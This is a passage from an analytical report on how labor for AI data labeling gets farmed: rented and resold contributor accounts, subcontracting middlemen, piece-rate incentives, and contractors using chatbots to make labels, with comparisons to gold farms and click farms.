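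Crowdfarms rarely subcontracted small tasks. Eleven firms told Wang and colleagues that finding an outsider and checking the result would cost more than doing the task themselves. Crowdfarms instead used small tasks to fill the gaps between large jobs, and 18 used them to train new staff. A middleman who checks the work needs a job big enough to pay for the checking, while someone who resells click farm accounts doesn't have that expense.

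Competition pushed prices down. Falling pay was the most frequent complaint among the 23 interviewees. One described a rival that won jobs with extremely low bids. He had also taken on a website project with a budget of 100,000 yuan, about $14,500, but the client kept changing the requirements and paid a tenth of the budget.

Crowdfarms worked hard for good ratings because these brought in new clients. Nearly all of the 53 crowdfarms asked clients after a job whether they were satisfied, and firms commonly made further changes for free. Ten had given up part of their profit in exchange for a positive rating. In the smaller study, a design manager described a client who quarreled with one of his staff and insisted on leaving a bad review. An apology and an offer of free designs did not help, so the manager gave the client a discount in exchange for a good review.

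The unpaid revisions gave the client better work, but the discount changed only the rating. A later client who looked at the firm's profile could not have told whether a rating came from revisions or a discount.

### Freelancers who pass work on

Ratings can also turn individual freelancers into middlemen. Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta (2017), in *Digital labour and development*, interviewed 125 online workers in the Philippines, Malaysia, Vietnam, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. The workers used platforms where clients post jobs and freelancers from around the world bid for them. Far more people wanted work than there were jobs. Clients had few other ways to judge a stranger, so they tended to choose freelancers with a long record of good reviews. Those freelancers could end up with more work than they could do, while newcomers with the same skills got none.

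Some successful freelancers hired newcomers. Jean, a transcriber in the Philippines, got most of her work from other freelancers, often people with more than 500 reviews. They typically gave her two to four hours to finish a job, while clients who had hired her directly gave her days.

Dalale, a Mauritian student in Kuala Lumpur, saw how much a middleman could keep. She offered to write an article for $15 when the client had suggested $50. The client instead chose a freelancer who had bid $23, and that freelancer then offered Dalale the job for $3.50. Had she accepted, the middleman would have kept $19.50, or 85% of the price before any platform fees, and the client would have paid $8 more for her work than she had first asked.

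This is a single case, and Graham and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate problems rather than to estimate averages, so it does not establish that freelance middlemen usually keep more than crowdfarms. But it shows that the split may have little to do with who performs the work. Dalale could write the article, but she lacked the reviews to win the job. Each job that a middleman passes on also adds a completed project to the middleman's record, which makes the next job easier to win.

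Middlemen could raise or lower the quality of the work. Dalale found it harder to write well when she could not ask the client what they wanted. But a middleman with hundreds of good reviews has a lot to lose from a bad one. In a 2015 summary of the same project, the Oxford Internet Institute noted that such middlemen may know how to find good subcontractors and can do the job themselves if one fails. It quoted a Filipino woman who hired local people to make rough transcripts, then proofread and edited them herself.

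Other freelancers shared accounts with people they knew. A Kenyan woman let a friend run her account and deal with her clients when she was away. One profile showed a woman with good language skills, but her younger sister did much of the work. Clients could not see these arrangements because the platform displayed only the account holder.

Workers also had reasons to misrepresent where they lived. Several Africans told Graham and colleagues that clients assumed they were uneducated or would work for almost nothing. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how pay differences between countries have created a market for European accounts on AI training platforms. William, a 26-year-old writer from a Nairobi slum, often changed the location on his freelance profile because he believed he would otherwise get no work. Many of his clients thought he was in Australia.

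## What do these cases predict about labeling, and how far does the comparison hold?

Gold farms, guilds and click farms sold different things to different customers, but in all of them somebody counted an action and paid for it. Economists have studied this kind of payment in ordinary companies, where they can measure output before and after a change in pay. Their results help explain the farms and suggest what to expect in labeling.

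### Why piece rates raise output

One of the clearest measurements of how piece rates affect output comes from Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windows. In 1994 and 1995 it moved its installers from hourly wages to about $20 for each window and guaranteed them a minimum of roughly $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) used company records on 3,707 installers, who averaged 2.69 windows a day on hourly pay and 3.23 on piece rates. After adjusting for the month and year, Lazear estimated the gain at 36%. The published version (Lazear, 2000) gives 44%.

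In the earlier version, the same installer produced about 20% more after the switch to piece rates. Much of the remaining gain came from changes in staff, because the new scheme helped Safelite keep and attract fast workers. The effect also grew, from 29% at first to 55% after a year. Installers may have learned to work faster, or the slow ones may have kept leaving.

Lazear thought the case for piece rates was especially strong at Safelite because the company could find faults and assign blame. A badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, and Safelite knew who had fitted it. That installer had to redo the job unpaid and buy the replacement glass before taking any more paid work. Lazear gives no figures, however, on defects before and after the switch to piece rates. A careless preference label doesn't fail so visibly, and if the final model later gives bad advice about a lease, nobody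 can trace the advice to one contributor.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Applied to labeling, their argument runs as follows. A contributor divides her attention between volume, which the vendor counts, and care, which it cannot see. The vendor pays her a fixed sum plus a rate for volume:

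pay = fixed sum + rate × volume

Suppose a minute of attention tires a labeler equally whether she spends it on volume or on care. Any piece rate above zero then leads her to put all her attention into volume, because care earns her nothing. If labels made without care are worthless, even a tiny piece rate makes her work useless, and the vendor does better to pay only a fixed wage.

A fixed wage works in this model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it, so the vendor can simply ask for care. They also show that a piece rate does less harm when each kind of effort makes the other easier. Someone who has read the lease properly may write her reason faster, so a real contributor would not give up all care for volume. But as long as careful reading slows her down overall, a piece rate gives her a reason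 to do less of it.

### When carelessness pays

A contributor who skips the reading saves time but may lose the account. Leaving conscience aside, carelessness pays when

value of time saved > audit rate × detection rate × loss

The audit rate is the share of tasks the vendor checks. The detection rate is the share of careless labels that a check exposes. The loss is whatever the contributor gives up when the vendor catches her.

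Suppose skimming saves a contributor five minutes per task and she values her time at $10 an hour, so she gains $0.83 each time. If the vendor checks 5% of tasks and a check exposes 60% of careless labels, it catches 3% of careless labels. A contributor who always skims would then be caught after about 33 tasks on average, having saved about $28 worth of time. Skimming leaves her worse off on average only if being caught costs her more than that.

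The threshold rises with pay, reaching about $1,100 for a lawyer at $400 an hour. In both cases it equals 2.8 hours' pay, so a high rate does not in itself make people careful. A contributor has far more than three hours' pay to lose if they expect months of steady work and could not find anything as good elsewhere, but little to lose if they expect the project to end tomorrow.

Projects do end that abruptly. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, describes Katya, an out-of-work writer who joined several hundred others on a Mercor project. The project was paused two days after she started, and a manager canceled it a few days later. Such insecurity need not make people slack off. When Mercor offered Katya another project, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes later on a Sunday evening, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep, though exhaustion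 also makes careful judgment harder.

The arithmetic above assumes that careful people always pass the checks, but some careful labels will fail because people honestly disagree about answers. If a check rejects 60% of careless labels and 20% of careful ones, care reduces the risk of rejection by only 40 percentage points, so the loss must exceed $42 to deter skimming.

When accounts are for sale, a contributor who loses hers can buy another, so her loss is at most the price of the new account, any earnings the vendor withholds, and the working time she misses in between. If she already has spare accounts, she may not miss any working time. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that some labelers keep several accounts for this reason.

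Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled the general problem as a game in which strangers meet at random online and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If new names are free, cheats can escape a bad reputation by changing names. Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly for a while, because cheats who change names then face the same treatment. Friedman and Resnick proved that, when a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does much better. An entry fee can also protect the group, but it keeps out honest people who cannot afford it.

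A labeling vendor can put newcomers through a similar probation by giving them only tests and low-paid tasks at first. But someone who buys an established account skips the probation, so the rule that should deter careless work also makes old accounts more valuable to buyers.

The few known asking prices are close to the thresholds above which replacing a banned account isn't worthwhile. AlgorithmWatch was offered an Indian Outlier account for $25. With the same time savings and checks as in the example, a replacement at that price is worthwhile if it pays more than $9 an hour, though pay on Indian accounts is very low. Another seller wanted $70 for a European account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The threshold for that account is $97. After the reporters paid, he demanded $30 for software, then another $50, and never handed over the account. The $150 he asked for in total was above the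 threshold.

Swindles like this raise the real cost of replacing an account. They were also a problem in the gold trade. *Understanding "Gold Farming" and Real-Money Trading* (Heeks, 2010) cites a website that reviewed more than 400 sellers and rated only five above 7 out of 10.

Withheld earnings add to the loss. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker described earning $20 to $30 and receiving none of it after a suspension for breach of policy. Adding the $25 cost of a replacement account would bring the loss to around $50, enough to deter skimming in the $10-an-hour example. But the worker said the company never gave a proper answer about the breach, and a penalty this easy to impose can also fall on people who did nothing wrong.

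### Five predictions

Reporters had found people selling labeling accounts before anyone set out these predictions, so a few more examples would prove little. A better test is whether each practice is common under the conditions that should encourage it and rare elsewhere.

1. Middlemen appear where access is scarce or pay depends on location. A person with more access than time can sell some of it to a person with time and no access. If an account pays $35 an hour in one country and $10 in another, the two can divide the extra $25. Axie owners did this with teams that newcomers could not afford, and well-reviewed freelancers did it with clients. Food couriers and Uber drivers also rent out their accounts, especially to undocumented migrants, as a specialist told AlgorithmWatch. Brazilian click farms let anyone join, and dealers there mostly sold extra accounts, bots and training. In labeling,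 middlemen should therefore be rare on platforms that accept most applicants and pay the same everywhere. The prediction fails if they are equally common on those platforms, or if they are missing where the pay gaps between countries are widest.

2. Accounts become assets. A working account represents an identity check, some passed tests and a record of accepted work, all of which take effort to acquire, and a new user may need only the password. Brazilian click workers paid about twice as much for an Instagram account with followers and photos as for an empty one. In South American gig work, an expert told AlgorithmWatch, accounts can serve almost as a currency, and people may sell a valuable one to pay off debts. If labeling accounts are real assets, their prices should rise with the hourly rate and the amount of work they bring. Prices unrelated to earnings would count against the prediction.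 So would evidence that buyers almost never receive a usable account, because the trade would then consist mainly of cheating people who want work.

3. Effort shrinks to what vendors check, and software replaces it where software is cheaper. If a vendor checks only that the written reasons are long and fluent, it will get long, fluent reasons from people who never opened the lease. Click workers turned to bots when the pay per click no longer justified doing it by hand, and bots supplied more gold than human players did. The decline in labeling should be gradual, because people need time to find shortcuts and because careful workers leave. Safelite's piece rates favored fast installers. Where vendors cannot see care, piece rates favor skimmers, as in the lease example. A chatbot might even judge better than a skimmer, but the lab would then be training on a machine's preferences while paying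 for a person's. To refute this prediction, a lab could secretly re-judge a random sample of unchecked work and find it as careful as the checked work. It would also fail if changes in auditing or pay had no effect on care.

4. Vendors optimize the figures they are paid on. A vendor has limited staff and money, and improving a figure that the lab sees brings in more business than improving something it cannot see. Ten of the 53 crowdfarms in the Chinese study had given up profit for a good rating. Play-to-earn games offer a cruder example. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, explain that one person can trade an NFT back and forth between several accounts, which inflates a game's trading volume. Some websites rank games by volume, so the fake trades can bring a game to the attention of investors. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to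 statewide tests in order to improve her own performance rating. In labeling, the figures might be on-time delivery, agreement between contributors, or scores on golden questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in unannounced. The prediction fails if labs repeat the checks without warning and get results as good as the vendors reported, even when a contract depended on them.

5. Enforcement changes the form of farming more than its amount. A ban removes an account but leaves the payout in place, so farming continues as long as a replacement account costs less than it can earn. When game companies blocked one route, gold farms connected through other countries or delivered the gold differently. Prices suggest that even successful bans had short-lived effects. Heeks found that the dollar price of EVE Online's currency rose 72% in 2009, while the game's owner was banning hundreds of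 farmers and a major trader, yet that November it was still 83% below its level of June 2005. Final Fantasy XI may be an exception. Its publisher kept up a strong campaign, and its currency gained 18% over the same four years, though Heeks notes that an earlier starting date changes the picture. For labeling, the prediction fails if a crackdown raises account prices for a year or more and reduces the number of accounts in other people's hands, without a new method taking over. It concerns bans and detection. Changing what earns money, as RuneScape's owner did, is a different remedy.

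### Where farming and labeling differ

Farmed gold is as good as any other gold because farmers mine the same ore and kill the same monsters as other players. Heeks considers it impossible to identify farmers with certainty. Gold farms and guilds are therefore good evidence about middlemen, accounts and enforcement, but they give little reason to expect bad labels. The reason to expect those comes mainly from click farms, whose workers follow accounts without the interest that a follow is supposed to show.

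A label from a rented account could resemble either the gold or the follow, depending on the task. A Kenyan mathematician working through a Spanish account may check a proof as well as the account's owner would, so the label can be sound even though the lab's record of where it came from is false. But if the lab wants to know which tone Spanish customers prefer, the labeler's background is part of what it is paying for. Account renting could therefore become common in labeling without making every kind of label worse.

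Labs also have more reason than most click-farm clients to care about the quality of what they buy. A personal trainer who buys followers may be satisfied with a higher follower count, but a lab that buys careless labels gets a worse model. The lab can also check labels before using them. Checking half the tasks instead of 5% would lower the $28 threshold to $2.80, less than the price of any account on offer.

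Checking short comparisons is expensive because a second reading takes as long as the first. Longer tasks may be easier to check. On Katya's first project, each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. They could probably read a finished list of criteria much faster than she could write one. Carelessness should therefore be a bigger problem in short comparisons than in long written tasks.

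Many labeling projects pay by the hour, which gives labelers much less reason to rush. For work whose quality is hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend a fixed wage combined with restrictions on what else the worker can do. Mercor combined the two for Katya, who had to install monitoring software before she could start. In 1991 Holmstrom and Milgrom expected people who worked from home to depend more on performance pay, but software that monitors a home computer makes such pay less necessary.

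Hourly pay with a strict target still discourages careful reading and does nothing to discourage account renting. If a platform pays more in Spain than in Kenya, a Spanish account holder and a Kenyan worker can both profit by splitting the difference, whether the platform pays by the hour or by the task. The predictions about middlemen and accounts therefore do not depend on piece rates.

Axie's payouts depended on new players joining, but labs pay contributors with money from customers and investors. Yu and colleagues note that critics called games like Axie Ponzi schemes because they combined high returns with a high cost of entry. In labeling, new contributors compete for the same tasks, which tends to lower everyone's earnings. A slowdown in recruitment should therefore not make labeling collapse the way Axie did. Contributors can still lose their income suddenly, but the likely cause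 is a decision by one of the few labs that buy most of the work.

The historical record also over-represents schemes large enough to be noticed. Reporters are more likely to write about a guild with 20,000 scholars than about two cousins who share an account. Heeks suggests that gold farms may even have stayed small to avoid tax officials and game companies. Payout schemes that nobody farmed are even harder to find, because there was no farming to report. There may be many employers like Safelite, which paid piece rates but could penalize bad work, and studies of farming would not include them. The farming cases can therefore help predict how people will organize if they farm labels, but not what share of labels they will farm.

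## Have middlemen and rented accounts appeared in AI labeling?

Reporters have found people selling and renting out accounts on AI training platforms, and researchers have found vendors that openly pass work to partner organizations. The evidence shows that the account trade exists and how it works, but nobody has published the share of labels made through rented accounts.

### Inside the account market

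Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers investigated the trade in accounts for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated systems. They started with Facebook posts that looked like job ads but came from people buying and selling accounts. These traders mentioned Outlier most often and also offered accounts for CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. One post led to a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members called "Remotask Accounts", which had no apparent official link to Scale AI's Remotasks. The man who ran it had a Kenyan phone number and advertised verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines.

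In that group, the reporters posed as a resident of Spain called Bartolome. A man calling himself Felix soon asked to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name, to use himself or perhaps sell. He said he obtained ten such accounts a day. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked Bartolome for photo ID.

For a second experiment, they posed as Tudor, a Romanian with an Outlier account. They advertised on Facebook for "taskers", people who work through someone else's account, and offered 40% of the earnings. They spoke to seven people. One wanted to sell access to an Indian account, and the other six were Kenyans looking for work. Victor said he had worked on a Canadian account the week before and that its owner gave him 50%. Jonathan, who specialized in math problems, said he had used an Italian account until the project disappeared. Both sent images as proof.

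A third Kenyan, Mugo, offered a team of taskers. He said they could handle accounts in mathematics, physics and chemistry, but that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he could not work out why. Unlike Axie managers, who needed players for their spare Axies, Mugo had workers and needed accounts for them. He also claimed to be a project lead at Remotasks, which AlgorithmWatch thought unlikely because the company had already left Kenya.

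All of this comes from a few online conversations with strangers who wanted money or work. The reporters tried only once to buy an account, and the seller took their $100 and delivered nothing. Someone who never delivers can advertise any price and any number of accounts, so the $70 first asked for that account and Felix's ten accounts a day are weak evidence about the real market. The taskers are somewhat more credible because they were offering their own labor and two of them had some evidence of their work, but they were also trying to impress a possible employer.

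The $70 price would have been suspicious even if the seller had seemed honest. He claimed the account paid $35 an hour. At that rate, a buyer would recover the price in two hours, and the seller could have made $70 from four hours of someone else's work by renting the account out on Victor's terms. The low price is hard to explain unless he had no account or expected it to stop earning soon. Victor's Canadian account, for example, had no tasks the week he spoke to the reporters.

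The prediction that accounts become assets is therefore only partly confirmed. The two known asking prices, $25 for an Indian account and $70 for a European one, differ in the expected direction, but two prices cannot establish a pattern, especially when one came from a swindler. The rentals are stronger evidence. Victor had found an owner who could take half of his earnings in exchange for access, so the account must have been worth something.

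### Why pay by country creates the trade

AlgorithmWatch found that Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each contributor's country, so the same work can pay far more through a European account than through an Indian or Kenyan one. If a Kenyan who could otherwise earn $2 an hour works through an account that pays $35, the worker and the account's owner have an extra $33 an hour to divide.

The tasker would get $14 and the owner $21 on Tudor's terms, and each would get $17.50 on Victor's. These sums are only an illustration, since the $2 is invented and the $35 is the swindler's figure, but the incentive would remain at much lower rates. Even at $10 an hour, a tasker who kept 40% would make $4, twice what the Kenyan in this example could earn otherwise. Because both parties gain, neither has any reason to report the other.

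Some pay differences reflect a difference in the product. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, writes that recordings of Spanish from Spain can pay over three times as much as recordings from Latin America. Mushro is affiliated with a data vendor, Sapien AI, and gives no source for the ratio. Customers who pay this premium want a particular accent, and they can hear whether they got it. By contrast, a lab that pays extra for an Italian mathematician to solve an equation may get exactly the same answer from Jonathan in Nairobi. Written preference labels are harder to classify, because the lab may want Italian tastes but can't easily recognize them in a choice between A and B.

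Victor's 50% is less than the 70% a Yield Guild Games scholar kept, though some independent Axie owners left their scholars 50% or less. His is also the only split that an account owner and a tasker are known to have agreed on, since the reporters chose the 40% themselves. Victor called their offer "not bad", which suggests it was at least close to the going rate.

The owner's share is surprisingly large given how little an account costs to open. An Axie owner had to buy a team, which cost over $1,000 at the height of the boom. The owner of a labeling account provides a name, a country of residence and identity documents, and risks losing the account or having personal information misused. The share is presumably high because few people in rich countries are willing to lend their identities, compared with the number of people elsewhere who want the work.

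In Victor's case, the owner also seems to have received the money first and then passed Victor his half, just as scholars' tokens went to the owner's wallet. A tasker has even less recourse than a scholar did, because complaining to Outlier about an unpaid share means admitting to breaking its rules, whereas Sky Mavis tolerated scholarships.

Workers face barriers based on country as well as pay. Remotasks had a large operation in Kenya until it closed there in March 2024, leaving many experienced workers without a legitimate way in. The reporter Jon Gold wrote that it also shut down in Nigeria and Pakistan and stopped accepting new workers in several other countries, including Thailand. The company attributed the closures to "enhanced security protocols". Futurism, citing the magazine Inc., described memos and guidelines at Scale that called for rejecting or removing contributors from Egypt,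 Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies.

If Scale did exclude whole countries to stop cheating, it may also have increased demand for rented accounts. An honest Kenyan chemist who could once have signed up under her own name would now need to use someone else's account.

Workers who do get in may still have no tasks. In GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype*, journalists Cleary and Arends describe their investigation of a vendor called Mindrift. Most of the workers they heard about had waited months for a first task, while Mindrift advertised hundreds of jobs a week. They collected 5,770 postings and found only 144 distinct jobs among them. They suggest that constant recruitment helps a vendor persuade clients that it has workers ready. Mushro describes a Venezuelan mother who logs in to Remotasks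 at 4 a.m. because the tasks may be gone 15 minutes later.

These accounts reveal a flaw in the first prediction, that middlemen should be rare on platforms that accept most applicants and pay the same everywhere. A platform can accept nearly everyone and still give most of them no work. An account with a steady supply of tasks would then be scarce, and its owner could profit by sharing it with a neighbor who earns the same official rate. The prediction should therefore be about access to tasks, which acceptance rates alone measure poorly.

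With that correction, the evidence fits the half of the prediction about where middlemen should appear. The taskers came from a country that Remotasks had left, they worked through Canadian and Italian accounts, and few people wanted Indian ones. The other half is untested, because nobody has looked for account renting on platforms where pay is equal and tasks are plentiful. Outlier's prominence in the Facebook groups may only reflect its size. It has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), so it might top the list even if renting were equally common on every platform.

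### How large is the trade?

Business Insider's *AI training is booming*, the widest search so far, counted at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 "groups and pieces of content" after the reporters alerted it, so it may have removed far fewer than 40 groups. The major vendors forbid account reselling and say they have safeguards against it, but sellers continued to advertise on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram.

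Business Insider also obtained internal Scale documents, which showed that the company had struggled for years with fraudulent accounts, duplicate accounts and people disguising their location. It had barred users in some countries from certain projects to reduce cheating. This is stronger evidence than the advertisements, because Scale had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem in its own records. But these kinds of misconduct don't necessarily involve rented accounts. A duplicate account may belong to one person who wants more tasks and isn't sharing the earnings with anyone. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes Scale spreadsheets that marked some contractors as "cheating", but that label could also apply to a contractor who pasted in a chatbot's answers under their own name.

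AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the tasks. Outlier's spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, and that the company monitors behavior for signs of fraud, investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them as necessary. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the company had started banning many more people and was investigating the rings on Facebook. Mugo's complaint about his 40 accounts is consistent with this, so Outlier probably catches some of the traded accounts.

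The available numbers are not enough for a useful estimate. Mugo's 40 accounts would be one in every 22,500 on Outlier. Felix's ten accounts a day would add up to 3,650 in a year, or 0.4% of Outlier's total. If each of the 100 Facebook groups had 1,000 members, they would contain 100,000 people, equal to 11% of Outlier's freelancers. But the 1,000 figure comes from a single WhatsApp group, the same person can join many groups, and some members are swindlers or their victims.

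Even an accurate count of rented accounts would not be enough to estimate their share of the labels. Many registered contributors do little or no work, while someone who has paid for access has a strong incentive to use it. If 1% of accounts were rented and each produced five times as many labels as the average account, they would supply about 5% of the labels. The share could also be much higher on a well-paid mathematics project than across the whole platform.

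### Declared subcontractors

Many extra layers in the supply chain are no secret, at least to the companies involved. SOMO, a Dutch research center that studies multinational corporations, found that Amazon apparently works with 18 data firms and that Google and Microsoft each work with 15. Tech Policy Press, citing the same research, reported that almost 500 companies collect and label AI data. Some of these suppliers subcontract in turn.

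The most detailed account of such an arrangement is in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025), which studied Humans in the Loop for nearly a year. This Bulgarian company offers data work to refugees and other people affected by war. It hires some workers directly in Bulgaria and reaches the rest through charities and small businesses. At the end of the study, it had partners in Syria, Afghanistan, Kenya and Lebanon. It averaged 125 active workers a quarter, most of them in Syria. They mark up images and monitor live systems instead of comparing chatbot answers, but the chain of payment is similar.

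Humans in the Loop pays each partner 20% of a project's total cost, on top of the money for the workers. This is close to the share Chinese crowdfarms kept when they reposted work. In return, the partner finds workers where the company has no staff, assigns their tasks, delivers their pay and sometimes provides an office. The company, which is Bulgarian, would struggle to do this alone in Syria, where war and international sanctions complicate even a bank transfer.

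Humans in the Loop knew who its partners were but knew little about what happened beyond them. Its minimum rate was €4 an hour when the study began. One worker told Alyanak and colleagues that a payment of about €4.23 had shrunk to €3 by the time it arrived. When the company began asking a sample of workers how much they had received, it found that some could be losing up to 40% to bank charges, currency conversion and taxes. A 40% loss would reduce the minimum rate to €2.40 an hour. Some workers also had no way to contact the company to complain.

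Humans in the Loop raised the minimum to €5 and capped partners' deductions for bank and conversion fees at 10%, which should leave workers at least €4.50 before tax. It now requires partners to supply the details of every new worker and surveys at least 10% of workers each quarter about their pay. It could make these changes because it had contracts with the partners that it could rewrite.

Alyanak and colleagues had only 19 survey responses and six interviews from workers. The company had volunteered for the evaluation, so it is probably more conscientious than most. If it could not see how much money reached its workers through one declared partner, a lab that buys from a dozen or more vendors is unlikely to know what happens two or three steps away.

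### Recruiters and family firms

A recruiter who introduces a worker to a vendor and then steps aside need not hide anything, because the vendor can register and pay the worker directly. But some middlemen stay involved. Rest of World's *The hidden Kenyan workers training China’s AI models* describes "opaque networks of middlemen" who use WhatsApp groups to organize students and recent graduates. These workers label thousands of videos a day for Chinese AI companies. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, which summarizes the same investigation, reports that the workers have no contracts and earn as little as $5.42 for shifts of up to 12 hours, or about 45 cents an hour for a full shift.

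These workers get the job through the WhatsApp group, so they do not need to borrow an account. The middlemen supply contacts and supervision. Without contracts, it is hard for anyone further up the chain to establish who did the work or what they earned. How much the middlemen keep is unknown.

In Madagascar, some workers have become middlemen. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) found that people with high ratings on international marketplaces win tasks and share them with relatives and friends without formally employing them. They work in living rooms or cybercafés. Working alone from home is less common because internet connections are expensive, so the organizer provides a connection as well as a rating that attracts clients. The tasks include data entry and transcription. Freelancers with hundreds of reviews had created the same arrangement elsewhere.

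Account sharing can begin without any intent to deceive. AlgorithmWatch notes that family members may take turns on one account, depending on who has time. The account holder can pass an identity check, but the check doesn't show whether a relative does the next task.

### What a rented account hides

When Humans in the Loop wanted to know what Syrian workers were earning, it could ask the partner for their names. A vendor whose contributor has rented out an account does not know that someone else is using it. The vendor's records contain the account holder's real name, country and perhaps a degree, but that person may never have seen the task.

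Other gig companies have the same problem. Fortune's *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (2025) describes accounts that let buyers avoid background checks. An Uber passenger can compare the driver with the photograph in the app, but a lab has nothing to compare with the letter and sentence of explanation it receives from a labeler.

The hidden substitution can also mislead a lab about how reliable its labels are. Suppose a lab collects three labels for each pair of answers and treats agreement among them as a sign that the choice is sound. If all three accounts belong to a team like Mugo's, one person may have made all three choices, or three colleagues may have followed the same shortcut, and the lab would mistake one opinion for three independent ones. The lab may also be sharing confidential prompts and unreleased model answers with people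 who never signed its vendor's agreements.

Work done on rented accounts may still be careful. Victor told the reporters that accounts lasted as long as the work was good. He was promoting himself, but an owner who collects half of a tasker's earnings every week has a reason to choose someone who can pass the checks.

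## Does label quality fall, and what does that do to a trained model?

Some contributors use chatbots to make their judgments, and vendors remove people for it. Outsiders cannot tell how many are never caught, or whether labels are getting worse, because labs and vendors do not publish the necessary measurements. The effect of bad labels on a model is easier to work out. Random labels mostly cost the lab money, but an error that many contributors share can teach a model the opposite of what careful people prefer.

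### Contributors who use AI

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, some projects had more than 10,000 people. Contractors may not use AI, and those who review other people's work may not even use Grammarly or a translation tool. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for breaking the rule. One called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another contractor said they had "needed a little boost" and used AI. They then received what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work.

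Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. Its spokesperson told Cox that Mercor's contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that the company immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Mercor did not say how many people it had removed. One contractor said reviewers had caught "tons" in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%. Even an exact count would include only people who got caught, and it would rise if detection improved.

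Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Choosing at random saves effort, which fits the third prediction. Saving effort doesn't explain picking the worst answer, which takes as much reading as picking the best, but this contractor wanted to sabotage the models. This is one anonymous account, and nobody knows how many other contractors do the same.

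In Brazil, AI use looks more like a way of meeting a quota. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes people who fact-checked posts and advertisements for Meta through the vendor Appen, which is different work from preference labeling. They had to judge 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, on complicated subjects such as politics and the country's floods. A completed hour paid $3.50, and in many cases the workers received nothing. They often had inadequate guidelines and turned to ChatGPT for help. A conscientious person could easily have done the same, since 90 seconds is hardly enough to check a claim about flood relief by hand.

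### How common is AI use?

The best measurements come from websites where researchers recruit paid participants. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) estimated that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used AI for 33 to 46% of the summaries they submitted. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), by the same group, repeated the exercise with 168 people on Prolific, a platform that specializes in academic research. A classifier judged 55% of summaries to be machine-written when the worker had copied text, and 9% when they had not. About half of the workers had copied text, so the overall rate was around a third. The researchers chose summarizing because it is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so these rates were probably higher than for most online work at the time.

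Newer results vary enormously between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed Americans on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using AI. They could not confirm this, and each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Pay cannot explain it either, because both groups earned $15 an hour. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together.

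When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% still appeared to use AI, and 29% answered open questions with things like "yes" or gave irrelevant answers. Making AI inconvenient therefore reduced its use, but many people found another way to avoid the effort instead of working carefully.

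*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI agents, programs that can complete a whole survey on their own. Among people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of five tests meant to expose an agent. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. These tests may miss a person who only asks a chatbot for advice, so the two studies measure somewhat different things.

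Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests. It was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so cheating this way would lose money. A labeling task that pays a professional $50 would cover that cost eight times over, so the low rates found on some survey sites may not carry over to well-paid labeling.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen AI-generated ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI to fill in part of the survey itself.

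None of these studies measured AI use in preference labeling for a lab. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of preference labels, reports that its two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, took several measures to keep annotators from using AI, but we can't tell from those measures how many tried. Vendors probably watch their contributors more closely than most academics watch survey participants, but AI use is much harder to detect in a choice between A and B than in a paragraph.

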